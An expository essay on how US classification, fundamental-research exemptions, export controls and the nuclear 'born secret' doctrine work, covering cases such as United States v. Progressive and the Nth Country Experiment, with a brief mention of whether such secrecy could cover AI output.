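# Government secrecy and dangerous scientific knowledge: how classification works, what it costs, and whether it could cover biology and AI

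## How governments make information secret, and what they leave open to scientists

Classification is a government's formal decision that disclosing certain information would damage national security. It restricts who may see the information, and most countries punish people who pass it on without permission. Governments have long classified military plans, the names of spies and the workings of codes. Since the Second World War they have also classified some science, especially the physics and engineering of nuclear weapons. Officials and researchers now argue over whether similar secrecy could cover parts of biology and artificial intelligence.

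The United States publishes the rules of its system in unusual detail. They come mainly from orders that presidents issue to their own officials, not from a law passed by Congress. The order in force in December 2026 is the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), signed by Barack Obama. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a unit of the National Archives, supervises how agencies apply it. The office's director still cited it as the source of the rules in August 2026, in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). National Security Council staff began an effort to overhaul the system in June 2022, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), but no successor order has appeared.

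The order is a president's instruction to subordinates, so a president can also bypass it. In July 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Donald Trump had claimed that freedom for an appointee, Bill Pulte. A former official warned that careless declassification could expose cyber tools, harm relations with foreign governments and get people killed.

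### What an official has to decide

Under the White House order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must also fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence methods, cryptology, weaknesses in infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. Finally, the official must expect that unauthorised disclosure would damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

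The condition about ownership matters most for scientists. Both this condition and the order's definition of "information" limit the order to knowledge that the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls. The order therefore doesn't cover a fact that a private person works out alone with private money, however dangerous it is.

The expected damage sets the level. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "damage" to national security, Secret if the damage would be "serious", and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The order attaches no numbers or examples to these words, so the level depends on an official's judgement. Two tie-breakers favour openness: an official in significant doubt about whether to classify should not, and one in doubt between two levels should choose the lower. Nobody can go to court to enforce the first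 of these, though, and how well officials observe either depends on training and discipline inside the agencies. (How much they classify without need is a matter for the discussion of secrecy's costs inside government.)

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information is secret. This decision may be made only by the president, the vice president, agency heads, other officials whom the president designates, and people to whom they delegate the power in writing. Far more people practise derivative classification, which means marking a new document secret because it repeats, summarises or follows from something already classified. Most people with a security clearance can do this as part of their ordinary work. An analyst who paraphrases two lines of a Secret report in a new memo must mark those lines Secret, list the source and copy over the date when the secrecy ends.

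To keep such markings consistent, agencies write classification guides. A guide lists the secret facts in a programme, with a level and a duration for each, and staff apply it to new work without asking anyone. Consistency therefore depends heavily on the quality of the guide. In fiscal year 2024, ISOO inspectors examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and found problems in eight. Two failed to give a level for each item. Three gave no specific reasons or left the decision to the person using the guide, which defeats its purpose. At another agency the guide met the rules, but none of the employees the inspectors interviewed used it or knew that it existed. Nine guides are a small sample, but the inspectors also checked 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors in 34% of them, most often a missing list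 of sources.

### Who may see a secret, and who may write about it

To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. A clearance is a government finding that the person can be trusted. Need to know means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires this specific information to carry out or assist a lawful government function. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to all Top Secret files. The need-to-know rule also affects scientific work, perhaps unintentionally, because it depends on the recipient's task. A specialist who might spot an error in the work, but whom no agency has asked to look, does not meet the requirement.

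When there is an imminent threat to life, the order allows an agency head to disclose classified information to people who would not normally qualify to receive it. The agency head should disclose as little as possible, to as few people as possible, and the information stays classified afterwards.

Facts that are each public can become secret when combined. A delivery schedule, a staff rota and a floor plan may each be harmless but together show when a building is unguarded. The order lets officials classify such a compilation if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not, and if that connection meets the usual tests. The ownership condition still applies, so officials can classify a government database of published facts, but not the same collection assembled by a private citizen from a library.

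People who have held secrets often also accept prepublication review, which requires them to show a text to an authority before they publish it. Intelligence officers agree to this by contract when they join. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such a contract against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government received the book's profits, even though it had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified.

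To stop someone who has not signed a secrecy agreement from publishing, the government would need a prior restraint, an order that blocks speech before it reaches the public. American courts allow these only in rare cases. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War that a former insider had leaked. Even when the government cannot block publication, it can in principle use the Espionage Act of 1917 to prosecute outsiders afterwards for passing on leaked defence secrets.

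### How secrecy ends

The official who classifies something must also set a date or event that ends the secrecy, normally within ten years and at most within 25. Records of lasting historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years, even if no one has reviewed them, a rule ISOO (2026) restated in an August notice. Agencies can obtain exemptions, including one for information that would help somebody develop or use weapons of mass destruction. The key design concepts of such weapons can stay secret even past 50 years. So the order's ban on indefinite classification is weakest for the kind of scientific knowledge most likely to be dangerous.

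Any US person can also ask the agency where a secret originated to review it for release, as the Congressional Research Service (2025), the research arm of Congress, explains. A refusal can be appealed to a panel of senior officials, whose rulings bind the whole government unless the president reverses them. The panel is slow. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them there because an agency had missed its own deadline. Prominent records can be slow to come out too. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board complains that a 7,000-word summary of what presidents' daily intelligence briefings said about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001 is still classified, against the wishes of the commission that wrote it.

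### What stays open: fundamental research

One sentence of the White House order directly concerns science, and it bars officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". The protection is narrow, because an official who sees a clear relation to national security may still classify the research if their agency paid for it.

The broader protection came out of a dispute in the early 1980s. The Defense Department feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through lectures and conferences, and it tried to restrict what foreign students and visitors could hear. Its officials had papers withdrawn from a scientific convention because foreigners without the necessary licences would be present, and other meetings were held in closed session. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences convened a panel under Dale Corson,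 a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. The Corson report found that a good deal of technology had leaked to the Soviet Union, but very little of it through universities and open scientific exchange. The panel argued that the country would be safer staying ahead through fast, open research than trying to keep results secret. It recommended no restrictions on most university work, classification where secrecy was necessary, and lighter controls for a small grey area in between.

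Ronald Reagan answered in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which left out the grey area. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2006) reproduces its central passages. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to industrial development or work that a company keeps to itself. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government is to classify it, and an agency is supposed to decide whether classification is needed before it awards the grant. Unclassified research is to carry no restrictions "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

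That last clause is broad, because NSDD-189 binds agencies but Congress can still restrict research by law. It has done so, for example, by barring people from certain countries from access to listed pathogens and toxins. The timing rule also has a weakness, because an agency can judge a proposal only by what the applicant expects to find. In 2000, Australian researchers working on rodent fertility altered a mousepox virus and unexpectedly found that it could infect vaccinated mice. American rules did not apply to them, but an American agency reading the same proposal would have had little reason to classify it. The directive also asks agencies to review grants periodically, but this helps only if the review happens before the scientist has told anyone about the finding.

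Later administrations have reaffirmed the directive. Condoleezza Rice, then George W. Bush's national security adviser, did so in a letter after the attacks of September 2001, and the president's science adviser, John Marburger, did so again at a National Academy meeting in January 2003. In June 2008 the Pentagon's acquisition chief, John Young, instructed the armed services not to restrict unclassified fundamental research or the foreigners who take part in it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. His memo kept the exception for restrictions set by statute and extended it to those set by regulations and executive orders.

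Officials had reason to restate the rule, because agencies kept departing from it. When universities complained about research contracts that required government review before publication, Marburger asked them for examples. Two university associations sent him 103 such clauses, which a sample of 20 universities had received over six months. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology refused such contracts, and Duke University renegotiated some and rejected others.

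### Controls that stop short of secrecy

The government also restricts a good deal of unclassified information. Agencies used to label it "sensitive but unclassified", or something similar, and each had its own definition. In 2010 another of Obama's orders, Executive Order 13556, brought these labels into a single programme for controlled unclassified information. The programme covers information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or holds, where a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy calls for protection. Readers need a lawful government purpose but no clearance. Adoption has been slow. About half of federal agencies had a policy in place by the end of fiscal year 2024, and ISOO issued new guidance for the programme in September 2026. Like classification, the programme applies only to information tied to the government, so it does not cover a private scientist's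 own results.

Export control laws require a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners. The Commerce Department handles technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department handles arms. If a researcher in Ohio explains a controlled technology to a foreign doctoral student, the law treats the conversation as an export to the student's country, called a "deemed export". Whether it needs a licence depends on the technology and the country.

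Universities could hardly function if this rule covered everything they teach, and they rely on an exemption for fundamental research. The Congressional Research Service explained in 2006 that the exemption lapses once a university accepts restrictions on publishing its results. Congress rewrote the underlying statute for civilian technology in 2018, but the exemption survives and still depends on freedom to publish. A review clause in a contract can delay a paper, and accepting one may also turn a laboratory's everyday conversations with foreign students into exports that need a licence. This partly explains why universities fought such clauses.

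### One finding in three hands

A hypothetical case shows how these rules fit together. A chemist discovers that a common type of sensor, used in underground stations to warn of a chemical attack, fails to go off under certain conditions. Both an attacker and the manufacturer would want to know this.

Suppose first that the chemist works in a federal laboratory and has no authority to classify anything. If she believes the finding should be secret, the White House order requires her to protect it as if it were classified and promptly send it to an agency with the expertise and authority to decide. The agency has 30 days to do so. Meanwhile, she may discuss the result only with people who have a suitable clearance, have signed the agreement and need the finding for their work. This rules out a friend who is cleared for Top Secret but works on vaccines and has no need for it. If the agency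 classifies the finding, these limits stay for years. If it declines, she can talk more freely, though the laboratory may still mark the result as controlled unclassified information or require her to submit a paper for review.

If she works for a contractor instead, under a classification guide that lists weaknesses in deployed sensors as Secret, nobody has to make a new decision. She marks her report Secret as she writes it, and from then on may tell only cleared people who need the result. That excludes the manufacturer's engineer, who could perhaps repair the fault in a week, unless the government clears him or an official agrees to release the information. She may challenge the guide if she thinks it is wrong, and the order forbids retaliation, but her appeal could end up in the queue of 1,200. If the guide doesn't cover the finding, she must, like the federal employee, send it to an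 agency.

A university chemist with no grant, contract or clearance may tell anyone about her finding, including the manufacturer, a rival, a newspaper or a conference in another country. The government does not own the finding, did not commission it and does not control it, so no official can classify it. There are some exceptions. If her result concerned the design of nuclear weapons, a separate law on Restricted Data might apply from the moment she had the idea. If she applied for a patent, she might receive a secrecy order. If a corporate sponsor had the right to hold back her results, describing them to a foreign student could be a deemed export. Otherwise, officials can ask her to stay quiet, but if she refuses, they would have to persuade a judge to grant a prior restraint.

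A federal grant would put her somewhere in between. Under NSDD-189 her work is open unless the agency has classified it, but the 30-day procedure also applies to grantees who believe a result needs protection. Whether a dangerous result is protected then depends largely on whether the scientist recognises the danger and has heard of the procedure.

If the university chemist published a paper, it would not release the other two. The contractor's report stays Secret until an authorized official declassifies it, and she could not tell the university chemist that the result is correct.

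In the United Kingdom the three would be in roughly similar positions, though under different rules. British departments use three levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret, and have no "unclassified" level in the American sense because nearly all their routine work counts as Official. The Official Secrets Act 1989 sets the penalties for disclosure by civil servants and government contractors. For most of them, prosecutors must show that a disclosure did damage or was likely to, whatever the document's classification marking. Members of the intelligence services commit an offence by disclosing anything about their work without permission. For the university chemist, the main difference is that Britain has no First Amendment, and its courts grant injunctions against publication more readily. In the 1980s they did so for a time against newspapers that reported on *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a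 former intelligence officer. Editors also receive standing notices with non-binding requests to take advice before publishing on certain defence subjects. Britain requires many foreign postgraduates in sensitive fields to obtain a certificate before they start, whereas American law relies on deemed exports.

### Secrets and information hazards

The faulty sensor is equally dangerous in all three versions of the story. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger in a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*. An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm itself or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom's definition depends on the content of the information and what people could do with it. It applies regardless of who owns the information, whether an official has made any decision about it, or whether the harm falls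 on a nation. Of the many hazards he lists, the closest to a national secret is the "enemy hazard", where an adversary grows stronger by learning something. Many of the others have no counterpart in classification law.

Some of Bostrom's distinctions help show what secrecy can protect. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details, because a capable person can fill them in. A classification guide can list data, but an idea is much harder to contain once a few people outside the government have had it. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which the facts are already available and the harm comes from pointing out which of them matter. Secrecy can backfire here, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea learns that it is worth pursuing.

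## Nuclear weapons: information that is secret from the moment it exists

The United States keeps most knowledge about nuclear weapon design secret under a separate law, which Congress passed in 1946 and which applies even to people who have never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as somebody creates it, without any official decision. Before the law passed, physicists had already tried to keep some of the same knowledge to themselves, and they met several of the difficulties that later troubled the government.

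### The physicists' own secrecy, 1939 and 1940

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, these could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. By 1935 he was proposing that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results privately. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists found the idea alien to science and suspected, because of his patents, that he wanted money.

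Szilard tried again at Columbia University in New York in early 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst. By mid-March their experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Physicists in Britain and Washington promised to cooperate.

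Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They had already published a first result, believed in open science, and feared that rivals would take the credit and with it the funding for nuclear power. They also doubted that a pact proposed by two refugees would hold. A press report had wrongly suggested that Americans had announced the same discovery, which made secrecy look pointless. In April *Nature* printed their estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Weart traces official nuclear research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to scientists who read it and alerted their governments.

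After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German physicists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard withheld a paper and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard saw that withholding work was a greater sacrifice for young scientists and suggested that the government compensate them. The government committee on uranium would do nothing, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

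In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published an important step towards plutonium, an element that can fuel a bomb. They had not seen the connection with fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, writing as a member of a National Research Council committee, asked journal editors to send the committee fission papers before printing them. The committee would let harmless papers through, circulate sensitive ones to a limited group, and eventually publish those with their original dates, so that authors still got credit for being first. Within weeks this voluntary scheme covered American fission research.

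### What the silence achieved, and what it gave away

The most valuable secret may have been a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbed very few, so graphite might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, eventually took Szilard's side. German physicists later concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water but never obtained enough of it. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

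That now looks doubtful. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and translated the German reports. They found that physicists on both sides had used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, and that Fermi's encouraging result was probably an error. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German theorist, had predicted the same figure in 1939. The German graphite was also too impure. By their estimate, it absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the graphite the Americans finally used. A second German physicist detected the impurities within months, but the army decided in 1942 that making purer carbon was impractical, and coke, the raw material, was very scarce. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and could give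 it the highest wartime priority.

If Park and colleagues are right, Fermi's number would have encouraged a German reader but not provided usable graphite. The number might still have persuaded someone in 1940 to look harder for a better supply. *New report* (2015), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summary of a historical study of Szilard, similarly concludes that his efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

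Readers abroad could also notice that the papers had stopped. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked for new work on uranium in foreign journals and found none. He concluded that other countries had made the subject secret because they were building a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to scientists and officials, including Stalin. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* cites Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for wartime science, who recalled that these letters were among the essential reasons the Soviet Union began a weapons programme.

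Kaftanov may have exaggerated. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flerov's letter. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) describes how Soviet spies had also been reporting on foreign bomb research since autumn 1941. Both the letter and the spies' reports were available when Moscow ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942. Flerov's inference was still correct, and he made it without intelligence reports. Breit's committee could keep the contents of papers secret, but it could not hide the drop in publications from a busy field.

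### From voluntary silence to the Atomic Energy Act

When the war ended, nobody had settled which of the withheld results scientists could now publish. In spring 1946 John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, had papers on the discovery of plutonium ready to print. He consulted Richard Tolman, a physicist who had led the army's review of what to declassify. According to APS News (2024), the magazine of the American Physical Society, Tate received guidance that "there is much that can be disclosed at the present time", but it did not clear any particular fact. He printed the papers, perhaps on his own judgement.

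Congress settled the matter that summer with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it control of nuclear materials and information. An early draft had a section headed "Dissemination of information", but after news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, senators rewrote it and renamed it "Control of information". A new Act in 1954 let private companies build reactors and allowed more sharing with allies, but it kept the basic scheme.

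Both Acts rest on a category named Restricted Data. In the 1954 wording, which Judge Robert Warren (1979) quoted in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, it means "all data" concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The law never uses the phrase "born secret", but the idea follows from the word "all". The definition applies regardless of who produced the data, who paid for it or whether an official has seen it, so anything on these subjects is Restricted Data until somebody removes it from the category. Officials still write guides and mark documents, but in theory they are recognising a secret that already exists.

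Information leaves the category only when the government decides that publishing it would pose no undue risk to "the common defense and security". The Commission made these decisions at first, and the Department of Energy makes them now. Where the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Department of Defense must agree. The two departments can also move such data into a category called "Formerly Restricted Data", which, despite its name, stays classified but follows handling rules closer to the ordinary ones. The government has removed much basic nuclear physics and nearly all civilian reactor technology from the category. Otherwise, the third subject would make a good part of nuclear engineering secret.

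A person who works out a piece of Restricted Data alone does not commit a crime by knowing it. The main offences are communicating, receiving or tampering with it, and they depend on the person's state of mind. Someone who passes it on with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can be imprisoned for life. The law originally also allowed the death penalty, but Congress later removed it. Someone who passes it on with only "reason to believe" that it will have either effect faces up to ten years in prison. Government employees and contractors also commit an offence if they knowingly disclose it to an unauthorised person, even without a harmful purpose, but the only penalty is a fine.

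The Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break these rules. The government had no such statute to rely on in the Pentagon Papers case.

Under the ordinary rules, the university chemist in the previous section could tell anyone about the faulty sensor, but if a physicist in the same position worked out an improvement to a nuclear warhead, her idea would be Restricted Data before she had told anyone. Restricted Data also has no expiry date and is exempt from the 25-year rule. When there is doubt, the information stays secret, because somebody has to act before it can be released.

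### *United States v. Progressive*

The government has brought only one major court case against a publisher under this doctrine. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate secrecy about nuclear weapons. Its editors believed that the mystery around the hydrogen bomb kept the public out of the debate on the arms race.

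Morland was a former air force pilot who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading, touring weapons plants and museums, interviewing Department of Energy officials and going through the *Congressional Record*. From this he put together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, though he had never had access to the secret. Four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, who had no access either, read a draft for the magazine and later described the affair in *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). They saw serious technical errors and some plausible ideas that were new to them, but could not tell how closely his account matched a real weapon. Most of them thought publication harmless. One, George Stanford, worried that removing the mystique might prompt some country to start research it would not otherwise have begun.

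In February 1979 another draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who urged the editors not to print it and passed it to the Department of Energy. The editors also sent the department their final version and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that much of the text was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued. The next day Warren temporarily blocked publication.

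The government conceded that some of Morland's facts were already public, but argued that his article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together before. The ordinary rule on compilations rests on the same reasoning, but here the government applied it to a private writer's article.

Scientists gave sworn statements for both sides. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, told the court that the manuscript described the essential design and operation of the weapon, and that he did not believe scientists outside the programme knew it. The Secretaries of State and Defense warned that the manuscript would help hydrogen bombs spread. According to extracts in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, scientists on the magazine's side thought that many competent colleagues at home or abroad could reach the same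 ideas from public documents and ordinary reasoning. One affidavit in those extracts placed the basic conceptual secret in eleven lines of the manuscript. Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist with full clearance at Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that design warheads, also supported the magazine.

The court received much of this evidence in secret. Morland and the editors declined security clearances because accepting them would have limited what they could later publish. As a result, they could not read parts of the case against them. Their lawyers could read those parts but could not discuss them with their clients.

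Warren ruled for the government on 26 March. He found that the article contained concepts vital to making a hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources. Even where its facts were public, he thought that recognising the relevant ones took skill as well as diligence. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb needs a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster by avoiding approaches that would fail. For comparison, he cited the French physicists of the late 1930s, who left a basic feature of chain reactions out of their equations without anyone noticing for about a year.

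Warren answered the argument that other countries would have the hydrogen bomb sooner or later anyway by saying that "time itself may be very important". Only five countries had built one in the roughly 26 years since the first American explosion. He also said the case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were historical, threatened little beyond embarrassment, and were not covered by a specific statute.

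The judge based his decision on what he called the disparity of risk. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage a constitutional right, but people could later correct the mistake, whereas wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the loss of liberty was certain and the comparison includes no estimate of how much the article would raise the probability of war. By the same reasoning, a judge could suppress almost any publication that touches on a sufficiently terrible weapon.

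The Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by veterans of the wartime bomb project, had urged the two sides to settle out of court. It warned that recombinant DNA, then a new technique for altering genes, might one day raise the same conflict between keeping dangerous methods secret and allowing public debate. Warren was uneasy enough to propose a panel of five mediators, including two senior weapons scientists and two people from the media. The magazine declined, and he issued a preliminary injunction.

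The lawsuit itself provided evidence that Morland was right, which the Argonne physicists had been unable to judge. The government had gone to court to suppress his text, and Warren wrote in his published findings that it was more accurate than anything in the open literature. In April the four physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that officials were confirming secrets in their own court filings. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but copies were already circulating and a student newspaper at Berkeley printed it.

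In May, Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified it by mistake years earlier. They withdrew it and argued that an error could not make a secret public, since few people would have noticed the report or understood its importance. Warren accepted this argument and kept the injunction in place.

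Then Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons, gave his own account of the bomb in a long letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order to stop the Berkeley student paper from printing the letter. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, a small daily in the magazine's home city, printed it, and the government gave up its case the next day. The ban on the magazine's article had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

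An appeals court had heard the arguments only days earlier but never ruled. So no higher court has decided whether Congress may make a private citizen's own ideas secret, or whether Restricted Data remains secret once people can find it in a library. Warren's decision was preliminary and does not bind other judges. It also left the intent test weak. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, which discusses whether the doctrine could cover the output of AI models, points out that Warren seems to have inferred the publishers' "reason to believe" in the harm from his own finding that the article was harmful. On that reading, a writer who sincerely believes that publication will reduce the danger has little protection.

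The record shows little sign of the direct and immediate damage that Warren thought publication would cause by speeding up other countries' programmes. The next countries to announce hydrogen bomb tests were India in 1998 and North Korea in 2016, and there is no public evidence that either relied on Morland's article. This doesn't prove that the article was useless to them, since a weapons programme would be unlikely to disclose its sources.

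### Designing a bomb without access to secrets

The government had some evidence of its own on what outsiders could work out. From May 1964 to April 1967, Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to acquire nuclear weapons. It tested whether a few competent physicists with no access to secrets could design a bomb that would give a small nation real influence.

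It hired David Dobson and David Pipkorn, then Robert Selden after Pipkorn left. All had recently finished doctorates in physics, and none had worked on weapons. They used public libraries and some computing help, and put in about three person-years of work over roughly two and a half years. They had no workshop or test site. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the experiment in writing, and Livermore's specialists calculated what would have happened and sent back the result. They chose the more difficult of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it seemed to demonstrate their ability better.

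Livermore's weapon designers judged the result credible. Dobson later recalled being told that it would have produced an explosion about as large as the one at Hiroshima. The summary the government eventually released is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot check how good the design was. Although the physicists wrote their notes from public books, the notes were Restricted Data.

The experiment is good evidence that secrecy could not keep the basic design of a fission bomb from trained physicists even in the 1960s, when far less was public than now. It is weaker evidence about how easily a country could build one. The team got quick, reliable answers from calculated tests, while a real programme would need equipment, explosives and failed trials to get them. The team also never had to produce the nuclear material, machine it or handle it safely. They knew from the start, like everyone after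 1945, that a fission bomb could work.

A decade later John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate supervised by the physicist Freeman Dyson, used public sources to write a paper on how to design a fission bomb. Phillips wanted to show that the government should guard plutonium more strictly. "If I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could", he argued, describing himself as a below-average student. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute. Nobody tested the design, and earning a good mark at Princeton is much easier than meeting the standard Livermore's reviewers applied. Phillips's paper therefore adds little to the technical evidence, though it brought the problem to public attention.

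### Did scarce material do more than secrecy?

Few countries have nuclear weapons, even if a few young physicists could design one, and the usual explanation is that plutonium and highly enriched uranium are very hard to make. The wartime American programme spent about 84% of its money on the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced them, and about 4% on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* also takes this view. It says that physicists around the world understand the principles of warheads, but that production needs industrial plants, and every country that had acquired the weapons when the report was published had needed a state programme. The report notes that some scientists think a small terrorist group could assemble a crude bomb from public knowledge if it obtained enriched uranium. This makes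 control of the material the main technical barrier.

Politics also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Many countries, such as Germany and Japan, have the industry to make them but have chosen not to, and neither secrecy nor scarce material explains that choice.

But the material is hard to make partly because the know-how is hard to get. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, took home designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The designs helped Pakistan build its programme, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If those designs had been in every engineering library, more countries might have tried. This is why the Act treats information about producing the material as Restricted Data, and keeping it secret probably matters more than keeping the basic idea of a bomb secret.

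Defenders of secrecy also reply, as Warren did, that it only has to delay others. Kovalchuk and two colleagues estimate that intelligence shortened the work on the Soviet bomb by about a year. If so, perfect American secrecy would have delayed the first Soviet test from 1949 to about 1950. They work at the Kurchatov Institute, which grew out of the laboratory that built the bomb, so they have some reason to credit its physicists over the spies, and the true figure could be larger. Secrecy also delayed an ally. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but the 1946 Act ended most of the cooperation, and Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, probably some years later than if the cooperation had continued.

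Secrecy seems to have affected how quickly countries acquired the bomb more than whether they did. A year's delay can matter a great deal during a war or while diplomats are negotiating limits, but very little if nobody uses the time to do anything differently. The case for secrecy is also stronger for engineering details that save a reader years of trial and error than for general concepts that a good physicist can rediscover.

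### Scientists who could not tell what they might say

The Act has little effect on most physicists. Few civilian researchers need to know how a warhead works, and the National Academies describe broad agreement among scientists and the public that its details should stay secret. But the Act hinders public debate and people whose work comes close to classified subjects.

These problems were worst in fusion research. In 1969 Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the private company KMS Industries in Michigan, worked out ways to produce energy by heating small pellets of fuel with lasers. He had also advised the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission treated much of the work as Restricted Data because it overlapped with weapons physics, and it let the company proceed only under an agreement that gave the Commission control over the information. In 1976 a Soviet physicist, Leonid Rudakov, described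 related ideas in lectures at American laboratories, and officials told his American listeners not to discuss them. By the time the Department of Energy declassified most of this research in the early 1990s, scientists in Germany and Japan had been publishing similar work for years.

Editors faced the same uncertainty. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* cut several passages from an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb and destroy 3,000 printed copies. The magazine's publisher, Gerard Piel, protested that the disputed facts had already been published. The Commission worried mainly that readers would take Bethe's word as confirmation of them. In 1979 Bethe was the government's main scientific witness against Morland, and the defence used one of Bethe's own articles on the hydrogen bomb as a source.

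The Department of Energy still follows this logic. It tells people with clearances not to confirm, deny or comment on classified information that appears in public, even when the published version is wrong. A correction would show where the truth lies, so the rule makes sense for design details. But it means that the people who know most about a weapon cannot correct a newspaper that exaggerates its dangers, or a company or politician that understates them. The Argonne physicists were free to advise Morland precisely because they did not know the secrets, and for the same reason they could not tell him whether he was right. (Secrecy can also hinder experts inside the programme, as when the government lost the knowledge of how to make a warhead material called Fogbank.)

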